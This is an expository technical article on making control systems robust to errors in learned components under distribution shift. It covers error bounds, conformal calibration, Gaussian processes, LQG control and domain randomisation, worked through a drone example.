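# Hedging control systems against errors in their learned components under distribution shift

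## Learned components in a feedback loop and how their errors arise

A control system steers a physical process by measuring it and acting on the measurement, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature and cruise control does with a car's speed. Each action changes the process, which changes the next measurement, forming a feedback loop. Feedback lets an imprecise machine hold a precise speed or height because the loop keeps correcting the remaining error.

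Many newer control systems contain a learned component, a part that engineers fit to data instead of deriving from physics. It may be a neural network that estimates position from a camera image, or one that predicts how the air will push on a drone. The controller's designer has to assume something about how large the component's errors can be. This assumption can fail under distribution shift, when the component runs in conditions that differ from its training data. A hedge is a change to the controller that limits the losses when the assumption fails but gives up some performance.

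### The vocabulary of control

The state x is the set of numbers that, together with the future inputs and disturbances, fixes what the process does next. For a drone it includes height and speed. The input u is what the controller can set, such as thrust. The measurement y is what the sensors deliver, which is often only part of the state and rarely exact. A disturbance is anything else that moves the state, a gust for instance. With time running in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, a linear system fits into two equations:

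x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + e(k)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves on its own, B describes how the input changes the state, and C describes which parts of the state the sensor measures. The terms w and e represent what the three matrices leave out.

Designers judge a controller by its cost and its stability. The cost is a number the designer wants to keep small, usually a sum of squared deviations from the target and squared inputs, so that both poor tracking and violent corrections increase it. Stability means that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations of the state. Feedback can stabilise a process that would otherwise be unstable. It can also cause instability when a controller reacts too strongly to a late or faulty measurement, overshoots, and then overcorrects, so that the swings grow.

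The design model is the description of all this that the designer works from, including what it assumes about w and e.

### Where the learned component sits

The component error is the difference between the learned component's output and the true quantity. Where this error enters the equations depends on what the component does.

Errors in a learned perception component enter the loop through the measurement. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) considers a car with a dashboard camera, where the dynamics are known but the controller receives only images. A learned map p estimates the car's position from each image z. The paper treats the camera and map together as one imperfect sensor, p(z) = Cx + e, where Cx is the true position and e is the error. The images then affect the control problem only through e.

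The error in a learned dynamics model enters the first equation. If the true next state is f(x, u) and the model predicts f̂(x, u), the gap ε(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u) acts on the system like a disturbance that depends on both the state x and the control input u. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in continuous time, where f gives the rate of change of the state.

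A learned forecast of wind or power-grid demand also contributes to w when the controller uses it to compensate in advance. But forecasts of other vehicles' positions usually define a region that a planner must avoid, so an error in them shifts that region's boundary.

Finally, a network may learn the whole policy, mapping states or raw images directly to control inputs. If the designer wanted the input π(x) and the network outputs π̂(x), the error adds a disturbance w = B(π̂(x) − π(x)) to the linear system.

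One machine can contain several learned components. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) describes a future delivery drone with separate modules for perception, predicting the movements of others, planning and low-level control, and contrasts it with a household robot arm that a single network runs from end to end. An engineer can at least ask which module erred in the modular design, whereas perception and control errors are combined in w in the end-to-end design.

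### The running example: a drone near the ground

Close to the ground, the air that a drone's rotors push down produces extra lift. The standard formulas for this lift assume a steady flow, but the flow around a landing drone is not steady. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the force from flight data, using 250 seconds of manoeuvres at heights between 0.05 and 1.50 metres followed by 100 seconds of random motion. Their controller subtracts the predicted force from the thrust it would otherwise command. On the real drone, this cut the height error from 0.13 metres to zero on landing and from 0.153 to 0.027 metres on flights across a table.

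The part of the force that the network fails to predict still pushes the drone off course. Shi and colleagues prove that the tracking error shrinks to a ball whose radius is proportional to the largest prediction error. The proof assumes that the prediction error has a finite bound over the relevant states and inputs. They justify this assumption on the grounds that deep networks do well on unseen events from almost the same distribution as the training set. The network also did well outside its training range in their tests, which gives the assumption some support, but a distribution shift can still break it.

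A reduced version of this drone is enough for comparing hedges. Let x(k) be the height error at step k. Over one step the air shifts the drone by a(k), and the learned model predicts â(k). The controller orders a height change of u(k) − â(k), where u is the correction and −â cancels the expected air effect. Then

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) − â(k) + a(k) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with w(k) = a(k) − â(k).

The cost per step is x² + u², averaged over a long run, so a height error of 2 adds as much to the cost as a correction of 2. The cost excludes â because every controller under comparison cancels the same prediction. The example also leaves out the drone's inertia (a fast inner loop turns commanded height changes into motor speeds) and assumes an exact height sensor, so e = 0 and w is the only source of error.

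### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

Engineers usually judge a learned component by its average error on held-out examples. This measure carries over to new data if they come from the same distribution, an assumption that the survey *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (2022) describes as central to learning-based methods. In a feedback loop, average error is inadequate even when that assumption holds, because it does not capture how the errors combine.

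Three learned models with the same mean squared error can move the drone by very different amounts. In a test set with as many examples one unit above the target height as one unit below it, suppose the first model's error is +0.1 or −0.1, independently and with equal probability. The second model's error is always +0.1. The third's is 0.1x, which is +0.1 for the examples above the target and −0.1 for those below. All three have a mean squared error of 0.01 on this test set, and the first and third also have a mean error of about zero. With the drone's corrections switched off (u = 0), the first model's errors typically move it by about 1 unit in 100 steps, since the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of the number of steps. The second model's errors move it by 10 units. The third model's errors multiply its distance from the target by 1.1 at each step, so a drone starting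 at x = 1 would end up nearly 13,800 units from the target if the error stayed proportional to x that far out. Feedback reduces all three figures, but not equally, and a controller that suits the first model may not suit the others.

A second difference is that a component in a loop affects its own later inputs, whereas its answer to one test-set example has no effect on the next. If a camera-based estimate places a drone ten centimetres too high, the controller lowers the drone, and the next estimate comes from an image taken closer to the ground than it would have been after a correct estimate.

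*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the mistakes made by a policy that imitates an expert. A policy that errs with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps when it runs by itself, because one early mistake can lead to states the expert never showed, where the policy may keep erring until the run ends. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the error rate on the expert's data would give 0.1 mistakes per run, but the bound in the loop is 10. Some problems reach this worst case.

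Errors can grow even faster when inputs are continuous, as they usually are in control. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the execution error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems that are stable both on their own and under the expert. The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations, each with an expert whose policy would destabilise the other system. In their simulation, sending no input gave larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller errors by the end. The result assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics, and sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid the problem.

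A feedback loop can damp a component's errors as well as amplify them. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (Fabiani, 2026) treats the change in a component's output when one training example is replaced by another as a disturbance to the system. The bound on the final effect then has two factors, the component's sensitivity to one example and the gain with which the closed loop damps or amplifies the disturbance. More data reduces the first factor, in several common cases in proportion to 1/N for N examples. The second depends on the dynamics around the component. A strongly damping loop can therefore make a mediocre component harmless, and even an accurate component can be hazardous if the loop is lightly damped.

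### Three properties of the error, and what drives it

The most convenient results in textbook control theory assume that errors are independent over time, have zero mean, and have the same distribution whatever the system's state and the controller's actions. LQG control, the standard design for linear systems with Gaussian noise, makes all of these assumptions, but the errors of learned components often violate them. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) warns that vision modules may have "wildly biased, state-dependent errors", and Dean and colleagues say that perception errors will not follow a Gaussian distribution. In their set-up, each image depends only on the state, so the error is a fixed function of the state. A car that returns to the same state gets the same error again, and averaging over repeated visits will not remove it.

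Which properties fail depends largely on what drives the departure from the design model.

| Driver | Independent over time? | Zero mean? | Ignores the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside conditions | No, conditions persist | Usually not | Sometimes |
| The controller's own actions | No | Not reliably in unfamiliar states | No |
| Agents who respond | No | Usually not | No, and it varies with the controller |
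| An adversary | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Changes in outside conditions are the familiar source of error. Sinha and colleagues mention a vision model trained on daytime images but used on night flights, and actuators that wear out until a learned dynamics model is dangerously wrong. Such errors persist, and they can do so even when the weather is of a kind seen in training. A perception network trains on shuffled images from many trips, but a single trip usually has one kind of weather throughout. The network's errors may average to zero over all trips and still have the same bias for the whole of a single flight, and the controller has to cope with that bias. Whether the error depends on the state varies. A steady downdraught pushes a drone by about the same amount whatever the controller commands, whereas a worn motor's shortfall grows with the thrust.

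A controller can also cause the shift itself, when its actions take the system to states that are absent from the data. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that collects data with a slow, cautious policy and then uses the models it learned to fly aggressively. Errors that arise this way depend on the state. Successive errors are also similar, because a drone at an unfamiliar height will still be near that height a moment later.

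Other people and machines may change their behaviour in response to the controller. Outside control, *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictions that alter the outcome they predict, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. In control, the typical case is a vehicle that forecasts its neighbours. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that once such a vehicle keeps a larger distance, its neighbours drive differently, and the data used to choose that distance no longer describe them. The error then depends on the controller's design as well as the current state, so correcting for it may change it again. The errors also tend to be in the same direction, since drivers who face the same gap have similar reasons to use it.

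An adversary picks the error, within some limit, to do the most harm. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as a case of performative prediction, and the boundary between the two is blurred, but a responding driver pursues his own ends and may even make the controller's task easier. The designer can assume nothing about an adversary's errors except their limit. An attacker might choose errors that look like independent, zero-mean noise if those did the most damage, though a constant error or one that follows the state will often do more. Assuming an adversary is useful even when there is no attacker. Dean and colleagues analyse their car under adversarial noise because such a guarantee covers every error of the permitted size, whatever its cause.

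In practice, these causes of error occur together. A drone that meets a new wind drifts to new heights, and both the wind and the heights then cause errors in its learned model. An engineer who has only a log of w may find it hard to tell how much of it comes from each.

### The price of a hedge

Since every hedge gives something up, a comparison needs two numbers. Write J(K, M) for the long-run average cost per step of controller K when M is the true description of system and error. Let M₀ be the design model, K₀ the controller with the lowest cost under M₀, and K₁ a hedged controller. Then

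price = J(K₁, M₀) − J(K₀, M₀)

protection against M = J(K₀, M) − J(K₁, M)

A hedge cannot lower the control cost when the design model is right, because K₀ is by definition the best controller in that case. The protection it gives can be negative, since a hedge that guards against one kind of error may do worse than no hedge when a different kind occurs.

Hedging can cause delays as well as extra fuel use or wear. A vehicle that keeps a wider margin around the forecast positions of its neighbours will wait longer at junctions, even when every forecast is correct.

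If M₀ holds with probability 1 − p and some particular M with probability p, the hedge lowers the expected cost when p × protection exceeds (1 − p) × price. With a price of 0.1 per step and a protection of 2, the hedge breaks even at p = 0.1/2.1, or just under 5 per cent. Under distribution shift, p is seldom known, and often nobody has specified the M that will occur. A designer can more often say how large the error might be, or how far its distribution might be from the one in the data, and most hedges start from such a statement.

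## Bounding the component's error from data

Before choosing a hedge, the designer needs an estimate of how large w or e can get. The estimate has to come from runs with the component in the loop, because the controller influences which states the component encounters. During each run, an extra instrument usually records the true quantity alongside the component's output. The drone in the running example has an exact height sensor, so w(k) = x(k+1) − x(k) − u(k) can be computed from the flight log without an extra instrument.

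The designer then reduces the logged errors to one number, such as their mean, a high quantile or their maximum, and records the states and conditions for which it should hold. The designer then measures how often the error exceeds that number in new runs that were not used to calculate it.

### Why a small mean error is not enough

Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, construct a case in which a learned component with zero mean error destabilises the loop. The system is x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k) with |a| > 1, so the state diverges unless the controller acts. The learned map returns the exact position between −r and r, except at a single point x̄. It returns 0 at x̄ and everywhere outside the interval. The mean error over the interval is zero because a single point has no length.

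Suppose the controller receives a target that takes the system to x̄. Because the estimate is 0, it omits the correction needed at x̄, and the next target puts the system at r. All later targets and estimates are zero, so a controller that uses only the current target and estimate sends no input, and the distance grows by the factor |a| at every step. With a = 1.2, the distance is 38 times as large after 20 steps.

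A quantile of the individual errors would miss a single state with a large error, as the mean does. A guarantee for the control loop needs a pointwise bound, one that holds at every state the system may reach.

The example is contrived, but isolated failures also occur in working perception software. Dean and Recht simulated a drone with a downward-facing camera and measured the errors of several position estimators at 2,500 grid points. Visual odometry, which matches features in the current image to stored ones, had very small errors at many points, but large errors at points scattered among them where the matching failed.

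Pointwise bounds require a lot of data. Dean and Recht analyse an estimator that averages the recorded positions of training images resembling the current one. If it accepts only very similar images, few remain to average out the noise in the recorded positions. If it accepts less similar ones, it includes images taken farther away. With the best similarity threshold, the guaranteed loss relative to perfect perception shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training images and p is the number of measured coordinates that determine the image. Halving this loss takes 2^(p+4) times as many images, which is 32 times for height alone and 1,024 times for six coordinates of position and orientation. The exponent does not depend on the number of pixels. The bound also depends on how fast position can change with the image, which is difficult to measure.

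Where the bound holds matters just as much. The simulated drone had trained on circles with radii of 35 to 45 metres. It followed an ellipse with half-axes of 38 and 40 metres, but when the shorter half-axis was 32 metres, it drifted out of the sampled ring, lost its position estimate and never recovered. A simulated car failed even on a path inside its sampled area, because the training runs had covered too few headings at each position. The region where the bound holds therefore has to be defined over every variable that changes the image.

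### From training points to their neighbourhood

No data set contains every state, so a pointwise bound needs some assumption about the gaps. Dean and colleagues assume that the error changes gradually around each training point. Let e(x) be the error at state x, and let x_d be a training state where the designer has measured it. Suppose that within a radius r of x_d

|e(x) − e(x_d)| ≤ S |x − x_d|.

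Since e(x) equals e(x_d) plus the difference e(x) − e(x_d), the triangle inequality gives

|e(x)| ≤ |e(x_d)| + S |x − x_d|.

The component's error at a new input is at most its error at a training point plus S times the distance between the two, where S bounds how fast the error can change with distance. If several training points are in range, the designer can use the one that gives the smallest bound.

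The drone model whose error was 0.1x meets this bound exactly. Its error at the training height x_d = 1 is 0.1, and its slope S is 0.1. At x = 5 the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, which equals the true error. A designer who can tolerate an error of 0.5 can let this drone fly as far as 4 units from the training height, if the slope assumption holds that far. The bound helps only while the controller keeps the system near its training data, a condition that Dean and colleagues build into the controller's design.

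To estimate S, they collect a second data set with many samples around each training point and take the largest observed slope, Ŝ. The steepest slope may lie between samples, so they add a margin. Let every state in the neighbourhood lie within ε of a sample, let L limit the change in error per unit of distance between any two states there, and let the steepest slope occur at least τ away from x_d. Then

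S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + L ε/τ.

With Ŝ = 0.1, ε = 0.05, τ = 0.5 and L = 0.5, the bound on S is 0.16, well above the observed slope. A grid this fine needs (r/ε)^d samples around each training point in d dimensions. For r = 1, that is 20 samples when the state is height alone and 64 million when it has six dimensions.

Even then the designer has to assume a value for L, which raises the same difficulty as S. The bootstrap, which draws new data sets from the old one to see how much a statistic varies, does not solve this. It works for many averages but, as Dean and colleagues point out, typically fails for a maximum. No resampled data set can contain an error larger than the largest in the log, and if the log is large, about 63 per cent of them contain that error and so have the same maximum.

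### Conformal prediction for whole runs

Split conformal prediction uses one dataset to train the component and another to calibrate a bound on its error. It doesn't require a smoothness constant. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in control.

For a feedback loop, the designer gives each calibration run a single score, its largest error at any step. With n runs, the bound is the k-th smallest score, where

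k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and α is the accepted probability of a miss, meaning a run in which the error exceeds the bound at least once. The brackets mean rounding up. The proof is a counting argument. If the next run comes from the same process as the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. It is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

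With n = 99 flights and α = 0.05, k is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest score is 0.5 and the largest is 0.8. Then |w| stays within 0.5 for the whole next flight with probability at least 95 per cent. If the controller corrects half the height error at each step, so that u = −x/2, the drone follows x(k+1) = x(k)/2 + w(k). While |w| stays within 0.5, a drone that starts within 1 unit of its target stays within 1 unit, since 1/2 + 0.5 = 1.

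*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that errors within a flight may depend on one another in any way, because the whole flight counts as one sample. For the same reason, 99 flights of 100 steps provide 99 samples, not 9,900. The flights themselves must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A designer could instead calibrate a separate bound for each step and add up the miss probabilities, but *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that this can be overly conservative. To keep the total at 5 per cent over 100 steps, each step would need a miss probability of 0.05 per cent, which requires at least 1,999 flights.

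A valid bound is finite only if k ≤ n, which requires n ≥ (1 − α)/α. A 5 per cent miss rate needs at least 19 runs, 1 per cent needs 99, and one in 100,000 (α = 0.00001) needs 99,999. Very small miss rates therefore need more runs than most physical test programmes can provide. Even with the minimum number of runs, k equals n, so the bound is the largest score and a single unusual flight can determine it. Simulation can supply more runs, but real flights are then no longer exchangeable with them.

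The 95 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets. According to Lindemann and colleagues, if the scores are continuous, the coverage of a particular bound from 99 runs with α = 0.05 follows a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5. Its mean is 95 per cent, but about one calibration set in forty yields a bound that more than a tenth of later flights exceed. A designer who wants more confidence in a particular bound can use the largest of the 99 scores, here 0.8, as the bound. The probability that all 99 scores fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^99, or 0.6 per cent.

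Engineers can check the bound on new runs. If the true miss rate is 5 per cent, the chance of ten or more misses in 100 new flights is less than 3 per cent, so that many misses would be good reason to discard the bound. In a simulated navigation task, Lindemann and colleagues repeated the calibration and test 500 times for each of three calibration sizes and found coverage between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent, against a target of 95.

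A single error bound for the whole flight can hide large differences between states. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space into regions and scores each run by its largest error within a region. A drone could then have a tight bound at one metre and a loose one near the ground. This requires more runs, because only those that enter a region count towards its bound. At a 1 per cent miss probability, each region needs at least 99 runs that pass through it. The miss probabilities also add up when a flight crosses several regions, so five regions at 1 per cent each can reach 5 per cent in total.

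### How much coverage a shift can remove

If the next flight is in a different wind, its score follows a different distribution than the calibration scores. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The score staying within the bound is an event, so coverage can fall by at most this distance. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short proof, which averages over the random choice of calibration data.

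Another common measure of shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a distance of up to √0.01 = 0.1, so a 5 per cent miss rate may rise to as much as 15 per cent.

The 15 per cent figure is a worst case. Two normal distributions with the same variance have a divergence of 0.02 when their means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores were normal and shifted upwards by that amount, the miss rate would rise from 5 to about 7.4 per cent. To reach 15 per cent, the shift would have to move a tenth of all flights from just inside the bound to outside it.

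The divergence must be measured between distributions of the score for a whole flight. If the errors are independent and each step's distribution shifts by a divergence of 0.02, the divergence between flights of 100 steps is 2. The bound on lost coverage is then √(2/2) = 1, so coverage could fall to zero. The score distributions may differ far less, but that cannot be inferred from the per-step divergence.

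A designer who can put an upper limit on the shift in advance can calibrate more strictly to allow for it. If the total variation distance is at most ρ, a bound calibrated for a miss rate of α − ρ still has a miss rate of at most α after the shift. To keep the miss rate within 5 per cent at a distance of up to 0.04, the drone's designer calibrates for 1 per cent, which raises k from 95 to 99. The bound rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the guaranteed height band under u = −x/2 widens from 1 unit to 1.6. If the distance can be 0.05 or more, no finite bound guarantees a miss rate within 5 per cent.

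*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) distinguishes shifts that change every score slightly from shifts that change a fraction of the scores arbitrarily. The first kind is easier to handle, because widening the bound is enough to maintain coverage. If a new wind adds at most 0.1 to any flight's largest error, a bound of 0.6 has the same coverage guarantee that 0.5 had before.

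The size of the shift is hard to know. Correia and Louizos consider total variation impractical to estimate from samples without the underlying densities. They instead bound the coverage loss, averaged over all miss rates, by a transport distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match the other. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also uses a transport distance, partly because total variation does not show how the loss changes at a particular miss rate. Its training method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2 per cent on six datasets, with prediction sets 37 per cent smaller on average than those of a worst-case approach.

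Both methods need data from the new conditions, so they offer little help before anyone has flown in the new wind. An engineer with at least 19 flights in that wind could recalibrate at 5 per cent instead, so these distances are most useful when there are fewer flights or when the new data lack the true values.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

The bounds so far come from errors measured after training. Some learned components also output an estimate of their own uncertainty, σ(x), at each state. Ideally, this estimate grows wherever the component lacks data.

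A Gaussian process does this by construction. It predicts a function's value from measurements at other states, weighting them by a kernel that specifies how strongly the values at two states correlate. In a common kernel, the amplitude s sets the typical size of the function and the length scale l sets how far a measurement remains informative. After one exact measurement at distance d,

σ(x) = s √(1 − exp(−d²/l²)).

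The estimate σ is zero at the measurement and rises with distance until it levels off at s, while the slope bound keeps growing as long as its assumption holds. For the drone model with error 0.1x, a Gaussian process fitted near the target would underestimate the error far enough from the target, because the true error keeps increasing and σ does not.

The values of s and l also come from the data. Engineers typically choose the values that make the training data most probable, then hold them fixed when computing the error bound, as *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes. With s = 1 and l = 1, σ is 0.47 at a distance of 0.5. If the fit gives l = 2, σ there falls to 0.25, even though there is no more data near that point.

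A test system in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) shows how far such a fit could go wrong. The unknown part of its dynamics is exp(−x²) sin(10x), which reaches about 0.98 near x = 0 but stays below 0.02 beyond |x| = 2. The measurement noise has a scale of 0.1, so data collected only where |x| > 2 would look like pure noise. A process fitted to those data could have a small amplitude and give a narrow error band near x = 0, where the function is largest.

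To turn σ(x) into a guarantee, the designer multiplies it by a factor that depends on the function's norm in the kernel's function space (its RKHS norm), which measures how large and how rough the function is by the kernel's standard. An upper limit on this norm serves the same purpose as S or L in the slope bound and is just as hard to obtain. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) finds no current way to derive such a limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, and cites experiments in which a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the problem largely unsolved and reports that practitioners often multiply σ by a constant instead. According to *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), such heuristics invalidate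 the safety guarantees.

Recent work has improved parts of this method. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) derives a tight worst-case bound but does not supply the norm. A tighter bound can make a practical difference. In the safe-control benchmark of *On Uniform Error Bounds*, an older bound by Abbasi-Yadkori gave the lowest success rate of those compared. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data with statistical guarantees, and uses the estimate to tune controllers safely in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must keep balanced.

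An engineer can also estimate σ(x) with an ensemble, by training several networks from different random starting weights, often on different subsets of the data, and using the spread of their predictions. This suits large networks and data sets, for which an exact Gaussian process becomes computationally demanding. But the spread may not grow away from the data, because networks with the same design and similar training data may extrapolate in the same way and make similar wrong predictions. Far from the data, a Gaussian process's σ(x) at least returns to its fitted amplitude, whereas an ensemble's can stay small.

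Conformal calibration can correct the scale of either estimate. Lindemann and colleagues describe a score that divides each error by σ(x). The designer scores each flight by its largest ratio and sets C to the k-th smallest of these scores. The error bound at every step is then C σ(x). The coverage guarantee holds even if σ is poor, although the bound will be unnecessarily wide in some places.

This guarantee still applies only to flights like those used for calibration, and a controller redesigned around the new bound may fly differently. If C = 2 and an ensemble gives σ = 0.1 at a height that no calibration flight reached, the calculated bound there is 0.2, even if the true error is much larger.

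## Treating the error as Gaussian noise

The simplest design model reduces the logged errors to a variance and treats them as random noise, as LQG control does. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, a little linear algebra then gives the optimal controller. Treating the errors as noise also determines which component errors the controller can handle.

### The filter and the feedback gain

An LQG controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements and a feedback gain to turn the estimate into an input.

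The drone in the running example has an exact height sensor and needs no filter, so suppose for the moment that the sensor adds noise e with variance V. Let W be the variance of w. The filter predicts the next height from its estimate and the input, and corrects the prediction by a fraction L of the gap between measurement and estimate:

x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + u(k) + L (y(k) − x̂(k)), with L = Σ/(Σ + V)

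Σ is the variance of the prediction error. Each measurement reduces it by Σ²/(Σ + V) and each step adds W, so Σ settles where these amounts are equal. With W = V = 1, Σ = 1.618 and L = 0.618.

For the feedback gain, suppose that the lowest possible future cost from a height error x is P x² plus a term that does not depend on x. An input u costs x² + u² now and leaves an expected P(x + u)² for later. The sum is smallest at u = −K x, with K = P/(1 + P). Substituting this input gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to

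P² − P − 1 = 0.

The drone's Riccati equation has the positive solution P = 1.618, so K = 0.618. With the exact sensor, the drone follows x(k+1) = 0.382 x(k) + w(k), at an average cost of 1.618W per step. The factor 0.382 is the closed-loop pole, and the loop is stable as long as the pole lies between −1 and 1.

In larger systems P and Σ are matrices. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the general equations for a cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu:

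P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q

K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The filter comes from a second Riccati equation of the same form, with C in place of B and the noise variances in place of Q and R. The designer can solve the two equations separately and still get the best overall controller, a result called the separation principle.

*Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) notes that the Kalman filter remains the best linear estimator even when the noise is not Gaussian. But the filter relies on the errors being independent and having zero mean.

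### Assuming more noise than the data show

A cautious designer might assume a larger variance than the flight log suggests. With the exact height sensor, this changes nothing. The noise adds PW to the expected cost of each step whatever the input, so the best input is still −0.618x. Multiplying W by 100 multiplies the predicted cost by 100 and leaves the controller as it was, so the price and the protection are both zero. (The gain does depend on W under a risk-sensitive cost, which weights bad outcomes more heavily.)

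With a noisy sensor the assumed variances matter, but only through the ratio W/V, which sets L. Raising the assumed V from 1 to 4 lowers L from 0.618 to 0.390. The long-run cost is now 1.618W plus the variance of the prediction error. If V is really 1, the filter that assumes 4 raises the cost by 0.22 per step, from 3.24 to 3.45. If V has risen to 4, that filter lowers the cost by 0.40, from 4.58 to 4.18. The hedge therefore leaves the expected cost unchanged if there is a 35 per cent chance that V has risen to 4.

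If the only sensor has a constant bias of +1 unit, the estimate ends up 1 unit too high for any L above zero, and a smaller L only delays this. A second sensor helps because the filter weights each sensor in inverse proportion to its assumed variance. If a camera and a barometer have equal assumed variances, half of any camera bias reaches the estimate. If the designer multiplies the camera's assumed variance by nine, only a tenth does. However, the two sensors' errors must be independent, and the larger variance makes the filter lose useful information if the camera was accurate.

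The filter can also handle a missing measurement by treating it as one with infinite variance. It sets L to zero for that step and lets Σ grow by W. With W = V = 1, L rises from 0.618 to 0.724 for the first measurement after one dropout and to 0.869 after five. Dropouts are more dangerous in an unstable process. If deviations grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and measurements are lost at random, the average error variance stays bounded only when the loss rate is below 1/1.2², or 69 per cent. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) uses a filter of this kind for robots whose object detector an attacker can fool. It warns that the position errors from attacked images are not Gaussian and that poor measurements can make the filter unstable.

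The Gaussian noise model can fail even without an attacker. In *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics*, Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang (2026) trained a network to estimate a four-legged robot's velocity from its joint angles, speeds and torques. The errors were close to Gaussian on the 108-second training walk but clearly not on a test walk, especially in the forward direction. A filter that assumes Gaussian errors can then give the network too much weight and diverge. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the Gaussian assumption with a calibrated range that contains the error with a chosen probability, which prevented divergences that occurred with a standard filter.

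### An error that grows with the state

In the example with the exact height sensor, the learned air model might have an error w = 0.7x. The training flights all stayed within 0.1 units of the target height, so the logged error never exceeds 0.07. If the heights were spread evenly over that range, the error's standard deviation is 0.04. An LQG designer who treats it as noise with this standard deviation predicts an average cost of 0.003 per step and obtains the usual gain of 0.618.

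In flight, the drone follows

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.618x(k) + 0.7x(k) = 1.082x(k).

The error moves the pole from 0.382 to 1.082, which makes the loop unstable. A height error of 0.1 grows by 8 per cent per step and passes 1 unit after 30 steps. The designer could not have detected this with any choice of W, because independent noise disturbs the state without moving the pole.

If the error is θx, the loop is stable only when K − 2 < θ < K, so the LQG gain tolerates slopes up to 0.618. The same loop would stay stable even if the drone responded three times as strongly to every correction as the model predicts. A large tolerance for one kind of error is therefore little evidence of tolerance for another.

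The designer can look for such an error by fitting a straight line to w against x. In this loop, independent noise in w makes the heights vary at least as much as the noise does, so 100 steps are enough to estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.1. However, the fit covers only the heights in the log, and it becomes harder with more states and incomplete measurements.

### Noise and variation during training

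Designers of learned policies also use noise, but they add it to the training process rather than to the design model. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes how DART (2017), an imitation learning method, adds noise to the expert's actions during recording so that the demonstrations include recoveries from small deviations. This spreads out the data in the way that Simchowitz and colleagues found prevents errors from compounding. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that the technique avoids compounding errors. In its experiments, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds.

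Later evidence is mixed. Many robot policies carry out a sequence of actions before reading the sensors again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested whether noisy demonstrations would let such policies succeed with shorter sequences. The noise raised success rates in some settings but did not clearly reduce the need for long sequences. According to the paper, this was not a clean test, because the scripted expert acted on past observations as well as the current state, which the theory does not allow for.

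Domain randomisation varies the simulator instead. The designer trains the policy on many versions of the system and minimises the average cost. Suppose that half the drone's simulated flights have an error slope of 0 and half have 0.7, with added noise of variance 1. For a gain K and a slope θ, the cost per step is

(1 + K²)/(1 − (1 + θ − K)²)

as long as the loop is stable, and infinite otherwise. A single unstable version makes the whole average infinite, which rules out every gain below 0.7. The average is lowest at K ≈ 1.11. This gain costs 2.26 per step when the slope is zero, compared with 1.62 for LQG, so the price is 0.64. When the slope is 0.7 the cost is 3.42, whereas the cost under LQG grows without limit.

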